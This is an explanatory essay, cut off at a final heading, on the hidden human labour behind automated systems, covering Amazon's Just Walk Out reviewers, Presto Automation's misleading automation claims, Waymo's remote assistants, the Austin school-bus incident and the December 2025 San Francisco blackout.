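# The People Behind Automated Systems: Remote Operators, Maintainers, Moderators and Data Labellers

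## What the hidden work is and why it stays out of sight

Hidden labour is paid human work that builds, runs or checks an automated system and that the system's users do not see. Most systems sold as automatic need some of it. Contractors label the examples from which a model learns, remote staff advise driverless cars, technicians test the signals that keep automatic trains apart, and moderators decide what to do with posts that software could not classify. Companies rarely describe this work in detail, so much of what outsiders know comes from press reports, court filings and occasional public disputes, such as the one in 2024 over Amazon's cashierless shops.

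### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon opened the first of these shops in 2018, in the lobby of its Seattle headquarters, and called the technology Just Walk Out. Customers identified themselves at a gate, took what they wanted and left without passing a till. According to Amazon, the system linked each shopper at the gate to a payment method and a temporary numeric code, which it used to track them around the shop and which expired at the exit. Cameras and weight sensors detected when a hand touched a product, and machine-learning models identified the item and added it to that shopper's virtual cart. The hard part is working out who took what, for instance when two people reach into the same fridge. Fortune (2024) reported that receipts arrived anywhere from a few minutes to hours after the customer had left.

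In May 2023 Theo Wayt, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, wrote that people in India worked on Amazon's Just Walk Out technology. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* repeats his account that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people there whose jobs included labelling images and video to train the model and double-checking some transactions. Retail Insight Network, a trade publication, quotes the figure that later became famous, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Hardly anyone noticed until April 2024, when Amazon said it was taking the technology out of 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods grocery shops in the US. The story then spread as proof that the shops had been run from India all along.

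Amazon disputed the headcount but acknowledged to The Information that staff in India labelled footage and validated some transactions. On its website, it called reports of reviewers watching remotely "erroneous" and said that nobody watched live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president and one of the technology's inventors, gave the fullest reply in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Kumar thought that 700 "sounds high". He said that staff did tag a significant portion of transactions when Amazon was setting up its large shops, but only after the purchases, to find gaps in the algorithms. According to him, people review "a small portion" of receipts before customers get them, but he declined to give the number.

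These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. In both, staff viewed video from a large share of sales in the early period, and people checked some of the bills. They differ on what share of the bills people checked. The late receipts could mean that people were checking many bills before they went out, but slow computing would also explain them, and Amazon said at the time that it was working to speed up its receipts. The figure that Kumar withheld would settle the question.

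### Building, running and checking

Kumar's description contains three different jobs, and it helps to keep them apart.

To build the system, annotators go through recorded video and mark whose hand took which item, and the model learns from thousands of these marks. When the system is running, the model gives each conclusion a confidence score, and if the score falls below a set threshold, a person checks the bill against the clip and decides. To measure the system's accuracy, staff review a small sample of videos because, as Kumar put it, the system "can't audit itself".

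The same worker can do all of these. Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) reported that the workers in India who labelled training data also served as backup reviewers for problem transactions. A single decision can also serve every purpose. If a reviewer watches an unclear clip and decides that the shopper took the yoghurt and put back the milk, that decision corrects the bill, gives the model a new example, and shows whether the model's guess was right.

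The jobs differ in what happens when they stop. If the labelling stops, the model works as well as before until the shop changes, though shops change a good deal. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that the new layouts and product ranges planned for the Fresh shops would have meant significant retraining for Just Walk Out. If the verification stops, wrong bills reach customers the same day. If the sampling stops, nothing visible happens, but the company no longer knows how often its bills are wrong. Complaints are a poor substitute, since customers presumably report overcharges far more often than items they weren't charged for.

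### Ghost work, heteromation, invisible work and the moral crumple zone

Scholars have several names for this territory, and each name picks out something that the others leave aside.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the best-known term for this hidden labour, "ghost work". Their book *Ghost Work* (2019) uses it for the human work that powers many apps, websites and AI systems without the customer knowing it is there. Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world* (2021) gives a typical case. A courier for a food delivery app takes a selfie, and a worker who may be on another continent is paid £0.04 to compare it with the photo on file. The diner sees the app and the courier but not this worker. The term mainly describes a way of hiring, in which companies buy human judgement in small pieces and sell the result as software.

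Heteromation, a term from the informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, concerns who gains from this work. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they argued that older automation aimed to keep people out of the system, while the newer kind pushes critical tasks back onto people, often the end users. *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) defines it as labour that people do through computers, for little or no pay, in support of technological systems and the companies that own them. The definition covers piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, as well as scanning your own groceries and writing reviews for nothing. Amazon made a similar shift in its grocery shops when it replaced Just Walk Out with the Dash Cart, a trolley on which customers scan and weigh things as they go. Some of the work of identifying the shopping passed from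 paid staff to shoppers, who do it unpaid and in plain sight. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applies the term to the moderation, data annotation and fact-checking behind current AI systems.

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss (1999) argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, which change with the context. Sometimes the product is visible and the worker is not, as when a servant cleans a house while the family is out. Sometimes people see the worker but overlook what the worker produces, and sometimes they see neither. Amazon's customers saw a receipt but no reviewer, and they saw neither the workers who sampled videos for accuracy nor the results. The term "invisible work" adds to the other terms the idea that someone chooses the indicators. A company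 can leave a whole workforce out of its reports by choosing what to count, as Presto, a firm discussed below, did.

Gray, Suri, Ekbia and Nardi mostly write about who gets the credit and the money. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish looks at who gets the blame. She takes the term from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the responsibility when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

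One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that, apart from the human failures, the equipment had been good enough. Elish does not excuse the operators, whose actions made things worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them. The control room was badly designed, a pipe had been clogging for weeks without management shutting the reactor down, and workers had orders to take shortcuts when testing valves to save time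 and money.

Those operators sat at desks that everyone knew about. With remote reviewers, the machine gets the credit while the system works, and the public may not learn that the reviewers exist until there is an accident.

### Why it stays hidden

The work stays out of sight largely because of distance. The reviewers are usually in another country and often employed by another company, or by none. On Mechanical Turk, customers see each worker as a random string of letters and numbers. Outsiders have had little success in counting these workers. The data scientist Panos Ipeirotis ran a tracker that recorded the tasks on offer every six minutes. Amazon banned Ipeirotis from the site in 2016, after the tracker revealed a sharp fall in the number of active customers.

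Moderators and data labellers also commonly sign confidentiality agreements that forbid them to describe the job or name the client. Companies withhold figures too; robotaxi firms, for instance, have refused to publish how often people help their cars. They tend to cite commercial secrecy, which is sometimes a genuine reason. It can also be a cover, if US prosecutors are right about Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website with one tap. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were making the purchases by hand. The founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly restricted access to an internal "automation rate dashboard" and told people the data were a trade secret, when the true rate was effectively zero. These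 are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent.

Marketing also helps keep the work out of sight, because automation sells much better than a call centre. In 2023 an Amazon executive likened the technology behind Just Walk Out to "magic". Gray told an interviewer that "we've never quite had industries so completely sell contract labour as automation". Amazon was more candid in naming Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a person concealed inside. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence".

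Companies may have more reason to hide this work from investors than from customers. A diner who gets the right burger has little reason to care who typed the order. An investor cares very much, because software can serve a thousand more restaurants at little extra cost, while a firm that needs a person for every order has to hire as it grows. Companies are therefore strongly tempted to obscure the difference. The best-documented case of one doing so is Presto Automation, a California firm that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants.

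*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying them. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company stated in five registration filings that its product eliminated human order taking. In the version built on its own technology, which it began to install in September 2022, software turned each customer's speech into text and displayed it to an agent in the Philippines, India or elsewhere. Agents entered every order, and software read back a confirmation. A better version, on trial from June 2023, still needed an agent about 70% of the time.

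Presto nonetheless told investors that its "non-intervention" rate exceeded 95%. The rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed entirely by an agent in Manila counted as having no intervention. One executive wrote in October 2022 that the company should not talk to customers about an automation rate, because the term implied that there was no supervision. In January 2023 another objected that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the shares had thought "non-intervention" meant no human involvement of any kind, and learned otherwise only in November 2023, when Presto, which by then knew the SEC was investigating it, disclosed the 70% figure.

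### How hidden corrections mislead an overseer

The Presto case is about fraud rules, but a firm can also mislead people by truthfully reporting how good its results are. An overseer, such as a regulator, a restaurant chain buying the product, or the firm's own board, usually sees the results after people have corrected them.

The difference shows up in the automation rate, the share of tasks finished with no human action. Suppose a machine bills a shop's 1,000 sales and gets 80% right, leaving 200 wrong. The system flags the 400 bills with the lowest confidence scores, and reviewers fix the 190 mistakes among them. The other 10 mistakes are among the 600 bills that nobody checked. Customers receive 990 correct bills, or 99%, but the automation rate is 60% because people handled 400 bills.

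In general, if the machine is right a share *q* of the time and people fix a share *c* of its mistakes, then customers see correct results a share *q* + (1 − *q*)*c* of the time, assuming reviewers never make a correct answer wrong. Here that is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99. Someone who knows only the 0.99 cannot work out *q*, because many combinations of *q* and *c* give the same result. The table shows four of them, per 1,000 bills.

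| Right with no help | Mistakes people fix | Mistakes customers see | Highest possible automation rate | Mistakes if the people stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 91% | 100 |
| 800 | 190 | 10 | 81% | 200 |
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |

Presto's first version belongs near the bottom row, although its publicity described a system near the top. An overseer needs the figures in the last column, which customers cannot see. Those figures also show why cutting staff can go wrong so suddenly. Suppose the 80% machine's owner halves the reviewing and picks which flagged bills to drop at random. Reviewers now fix 95 mistakes, customers see 105, and the error rate has gone from 1% to 10.5%. A manager who had looked only at the 99% would have had no reason to expect this. The remaining reviewers' work doesn't get any easier either, because they see only the cases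 the machine finds hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation in 1983.

The automation rate can mislead too. Presto raised its rate by redefining "human", but a company can also do it less visibly by lowering the confidence threshold. If the shop flags 200 bills instead of 400, its automation rate rises from 60% to 80% with the same machine, and more mistakes get through. So the rate means little without the machine's error rate before anyone corrects it. A fair estimate of that error rate needs a random sample of all bills, including those the system was confident about. A sample of only doubtful cases will make the machine look worse than it is, and a sample of bills that people have already corrected will make it look better.

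Amazon's numbers are hard to interpret for the same reason. If all 700 reviews per 1,000 sales happened before customers were billed, the automation rate could have been as low as 30%, and the target of 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales would have meant a rate of 95% to 98%. If Kumar is right that most of the reviews were labelling done afterwards, the rate in 2022 was much higher than critics supposed.

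### Whether the work is a passing stage

A common reply is that hidden labour is temporary. MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you* describes labourers who train algorithms "until they've automated their own jobs away". Some evidence supports this view. The first version of Presto's system needed an agent for every order, and the newer one needed an agent for about 70%. At the end of 2023, however, only a few restaurants were trying the newer version, and most restaurants using Presto's own technology still had the first. Kumar said in 2024 that the vast majority of receipts went out automatically and that Amazon was also generating synthetic data to train its algorithms. Shops have continued to adopt the technology, and VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another small shop adopting it in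 September 2026. Models have also improved enormously since 2022, and a company would be careless not to use them for some of the work its reviewers did.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has studied these workers for years, thinks the passing-stage view is mistaken. In *The myth of automation*, an interview with Arets, he said people have predicted the near-disappearance of human labour since at least 1801. He argued that data work lasts as long as AI development does, because developers must keep training their systems, adapting them to what new customers want and checking them for errors. Automation changes the work and often degrades it, without reducing it. He cited a rough figure of 150 million such workers worldwide, and rising. Gray has a similar idea, the "paradox of automation's last mile". As the Council on Foreign Relations summarised it, each technical advance creates new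 needs that only people can meet.

The two sides are partly counting different things, human work per task and human work in total, so both can be right. If a shop's reviewers look at 40% of 1,000 sales, that is 400 reviews. If better models cut the share to 10% while the business grows to 10,000 sales, there are 1,000 reviews, so the shop needs more reviewers even though the models have improved. Casilli's loose estimate of 150 million therefore does not show that any particular system will keep needing as many people as it does now. Falling review rates are likewise weak evidence of how many people the industry will employ.

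Casilli's case also looks stronger for some of the work than for the rest. Running labour is the easiest to reduce, because a more accurate model sends fewer doubtful cases to a person. Building labour is needed again whenever the shop, the menu or the customers change, though models can now produce some of the training examples. Checking is the hardest to do without. A firm can hand the sampling to another model, but to find out how often that model is wrong, it needs at least some answers from people who did not rely on either model.

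## How remote assistants help Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in six US cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a question to a person in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. Amazon used a similar arrangement, in which reviewers settled bills when the model had low confidence. But a Waymo car may be carrying a passenger while the remote assistant decides, and there are other people on the road around it.

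Waymo published an explanation of this work in 2024, but it drew little attention until February 2026. On 3 February Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that some of these staff worked overseas. On 17 February Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, sent Markey a ten-page reply that described the job in more detail than the company had before.

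### One request from start to finish

McNamara wrote that agents respond when the car's software contacts them, rather than watching the cars for trouble. The software does this in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if it could confidently continue without it.

Waymo's system then matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. Harder ones require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents can use only the tools they are certified to use.

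While the agent looks, the software keeps control of the car and keeps trying to resolve the problem itself. According to McNamara, it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". If an answer arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors show at that moment and can follow, delay or reject it. A 2024 Waymo video shows a car waiting to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. After each request, the agent returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

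A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the US, handles collisions, talks to police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. If a car loses its connection completely, its software should find a safe place to pull over.

### Advice and remote driving

Engineers call this remote assistance, and they distinguish it from remote driving. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, quote the definitions of SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most of the industry uses. A remote assistant gives information or advice, when an event calls for it, so that a vehicle can continue its trip. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by how the vehicle's software processes the person's input. The software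 takes an assistant's advice into account when it plans, while a remote driver's commands replace its own.

Some actions fit neither definition well. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) adds a category called remote intervention, which covers overriding the software without driving, for instance by ordering the vehicle to make a safe stop. One Waymo tool is a borderline case. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training.

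Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. Karen Steakley, Tesla's public policy director, told Markey that staff may take direct control of a car once every other remedy has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the car's speed at 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

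The speed limit matters because of delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds to the centres abroad. A remote driver sees the road as it was that long ago, and each command takes about as long again to reach the car. In the resulting half-second, a car driven from overseas would travel nearly 8 metres at 35 mph, but a little over 2 metres at 10 mph. An assistant's answer takes seconds anyway, so the extra tenth of a second each way to a centre abroad makes little difference. During those seconds, safety depends on the car's own software noticing that the scene has changed.

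The seven companies' arrangements, as they described them to Markey and his staff, differ a good deal.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where they work | Delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
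| Nuro | No | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | US | Worst case 333 ms |

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement issued on the day of the letter, puts the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars. McNamara listed the ratio of staff to vehicles among the things too sensitive to disclose, although it can be calculated from these two figures. The ratio overstates the load on each agent, since some of the cars are parked or charging. The count of agents also includes the Event Response Team, who have other work.

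The same figures give an upper limit on the human attention the cars receive. Seventy people on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make over 400,000 paid trips in that time, so even if the agents never paused, they could spend at most about 106 seconds on each trip, or under 11 seconds a mile. That is far too little for agents to be driving the cars remotely. But if a typical request took 20 seconds of an agent's time, 106 seconds would still be enough for five requests on every trip. The staffing numbers are therefore consistent with cars needing help several times a trip or only once in fifty trips.

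McNamara expects the ratio of agents to cars to change. Requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, so staffing need not grow as fast as the fleet. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which links to reports from October, Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. At today's ratio, it would need about 465 agents on duty. If it kept 70 on duty, each would cover about 286 cars.

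Whether it is safe to have fewer assistants per car depends more on days when many cars need help at once than on the average day. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes one such day in Beijing in September 2025, when hail made the cars of the Chinese firm Pony.ai pull over. Yu Fei, a remote assistant, spent several hours switching from car to car on her screens, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers. Waymo faced a harder case in San Francisco that December, when a power cut led to more requests than its staff could answer promptly.

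About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, for contractors that Waymo supervises. These agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and they learn the traffic rules of the places where the cars drive. All agents attend lectures, shadow colleagues and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and they retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain to regain it.

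Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time. These goals can conflict, because a second look at an unclear picture takes time, and McNamara did not explain how Waymo weighs them. He said that, to guard against tiredness, agents can log out for a break whenever they like, and the system passes their work to someone else. Practice varies widely at other companies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while the lorry company Aurora puts its assistants on 12-hour shifts.

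TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of its sites. According to McNamara, the auditors confirmed that the programme follows the industry's code of good practice and that the agents give advice rather than drive. The audit he described covered training and procedures, and he gave no figure for how often the agents are right.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

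Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. Its most important finding is that all seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Markey's staff also found that Waymo is the only company that uses assistants overseas, and the only one with a substantial share of assistants who lack a US driving licence. Delays differ so much between companies that each seems to have set its own standard. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff doubted this because of an incident in Austin, Texas.

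The findings about overseas staff got more attention than they deserve. Markey's office is right that a foreign driving test does not cover US road rules and that Waymo's delays are two-thirds longer abroad. But the research it cites, which suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can be dangerous, is about remote driving. The office itself notes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe.

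Waymo's refusal to say how often people help is more serious. McNamara said that disclosing the rate would reveal Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans to competitors in the US and abroad, and that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the cars send requests even when they could go on alone and usually resolve the question before a person answers.

The second reason is a fair objection to counting requests. If nine of a car's ten requests are answered too late to matter, the total exaggerates how much the car depends on remote help. But Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would meet that objection, and Waymo withheld that figure too. The commercial reason is stronger for one firm acting alone than for all seven. If a regulator required every company to publish the same rate on the same day, each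 would learn as much about its US rivals as they learned about it, though foreign firms would still learn something.

May Mobility objected that companies define these measures differently, so the public could not compare them. That is true, and it is a good reason for a common definition. The companies can evidently produce such numbers when they want to. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. It did not give the totals, so the figures show that the reasons for remote interactions have changed but not whether there are fewer of them.

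Waymo also declined to list crashes or near misses to which remote assistance had contributed, whereas Motional said it had none. McNamara signed the letter five weeks after the incident in Austin, which was not a crash and which Waymo may not have considered a near miss. Two weeks later, the public learned of the agent's part in the incident from the federal safety board.

### The school bus in Austin

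The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its preliminary account is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

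A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan. Markey's office wondered whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Someone working in Michigan very probably has a US licence. The connection from there had the shorter of Waymo's two delays, and the bus was still showing its signals when the car drove past. The incident shows that moving the work to the US would not have prevented this mistake, though it doesn't show that overseas staff are as good as American ones.

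School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the agent in its headline, although the board has not yet determined the cause. The agent could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that somebody else designed. The board has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent took, or whether the screen made the stop arms easy to miss.

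The incident also tests the claim that the cars refuse unsafe advice. Waymo's car did not refuse this advice, probably because it had asked for a fact rather than a path. McNamara wrote that the software is designed to reject unsafe *path suggestions*, and a car can detect a cyclist in the proposed path. In Austin, the car apparently asked because its own reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Its lane was clear, and driving on was wrong only because the bus was loading children. The safeguard seems to be real for collisions but much weaker for questions of what something is or what the law requires, which are presumably the questions for which a car most needs a person.

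The wrong "no" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. Because a wrong "no" is so much more dangerous, a cautious designer might ask for a second opinion before accepting a "no", or keep the car still until the bus moved off. Waymo may have changed its procedure since, but it has not published one.

Corrections by people can therefore add errors as well as remove them. The shop example in the previous section assumed that reviewers never introduce an error into a correct bill. They handled 400 bills, and 210 of those were already right. If they had introduced errors into 2% of the 210, about four more customers in every 1,000 would have received a wrong bill, raising the total from 10 to 14. The reviewing would still have been well worth doing, but an overseer would also have needed to know the reviewers' own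 error rate.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety and recalls, had already opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. A week later, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix software that could let a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

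In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal, the agency said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. NHTSA has kept its own total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and a query is a request for information, not a verdict. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, the failures cluster in the first months after the fix. It remains unclear how many happened because an agent gave the wrong answer and how many happened when the car went ahead unaided. The remedy depends on the cause, since new software in the car can help it recognize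 a stop arm but will not by itself prevent an agent's mistakes.

### The crash record

McNamara began his letter with Waymo's claim that, over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but a few illegal passes do not overturn such a large difference over so many miles.

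The crash rate describes cars with remote staff behind them, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. This probably matters little for crashes, because an agent who needs seconds to reply cannot brake for a child who runs into the road, so the car must deserve most of the credit. The crash rate also doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses, because an illegal pass that hurts nobody isn't counted.

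Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the cars have done badly at obeying school bus laws. His *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives a rough estimate that they broke these laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, though the cameras on Austin's buses catch violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Still, a car can be much safer than people in general and worse than them at something rare. One of Koopman's readers objected that a few unusual failures are acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths. That would be a strong argument if the public had to choose, but Waymo could have kept nearly all of the benefit while fixing the fault. Austin's school district had asked it to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped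 school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Waymo refused.

### What becomes of the driver's job

Remote assistance is only one of the jobs that replace a taxi driver's. Leah Kaplan, a systems engineer, has studied the others with colleagues at George Washington University. In an early paper, *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (2023), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston concluded that automation had transformed the operator's role rather than eliminated it. Kaplan said in an interview quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people who see a driverless car easily forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before". Remote operators, customer support, maintenance crews and the people who coordinate the response to incidents now do this work.

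In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied the whole taxi business, whereas earlier researchers had looked mainly at the driving. They combined government data on occupations with interviews, archives and direct observation. They found that removing the driver led firms to regroup tasks throughout the system in three ways, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The breakup of the driver's job is a clear example of distributing. Waymo's Event Response Team looks more like consolidating, since the same few people deal with the police, the rider, the regulator's data and the tow truck. Counting lost driving jobs or new remote ones therefore misses most of the change.

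The number of jobs depends partly on cost. Drivers lose their work only if robotaxis are competitive as well as capable, so Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, built cost models of an ordinary taxi service and a robotaxi service from the ground up. The cost of a robotaxi service includes its support staff.

Waymo reports 400,000 trips a week, which would take roughly 5,000 drivers if each made two trips an hour and worked 40 hours a week. It reports 70 remote agents on duty day and night, which takes about 300 full-time staff. This comparison leaves out the mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and depot managers. McNamara mentioned these workers but gave no total beyond "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities Waymo serves. The comparison also assumes that every robotaxi trip replaces a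 trip with a driver, which is unlikely. Even so, unless the local jobs run into the thousands, a robotaxi service needs far fewer frontline workers than the taxis it replaces.

### The rules

The US had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's staff finished their report. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and adds training and reporting duties. TÜV SÜD used a voluntary code from an industry consortium for Waymo's audit. California does more than most states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro says the department reviews its California assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

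Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's use of remote staff and announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for where assistants work, how much delay is allowed, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules would probably do the most good, since Austin gives little reason to think that location or delay is the main danger. Koopman wants states to adopt something like the points system for human drivers, so that a company whose cars repeatedly commit a dangerous violation has to stop operating where the problem occurs. He also suggests federal tests of how automated vehicles behave at school buses, red lights and railway crossings.

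Other countries' laws distinguish remote advice from remote control. Germany, the UK and the US all allow remote support for automated vehicles, but Germany still prohibited remote driving when Wolf and colleagues wrote in 2025. On 1 December 2025, a German regulation on remotely driven vehicles, the StVFernLV, began to allow it on public roads for operators with a permit.

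## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then cross in turn, but sometimes a car waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross. This normally takes seconds, but that evening so many cars sent requests at once that they stood waiting in the road. Mission Local (2025) reported groups of up to five cars at a corner.

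### The order of events

Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or recalling them to the depot. It reopened the next day, except where the power was still out.

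*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account of that hour. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo across Grant Avenue blocked one of their units. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was texting Waymo's co-chief executive about the same fire engine, according to messages obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and reprinted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

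An overloaded queue does not explain one of the blockages. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo in the way and had to move it to let other units in, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because Waymo let trips in progress finish and cars heading to the kerb or the depot still had to cross dark junctions. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

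### Counting the stopped cars

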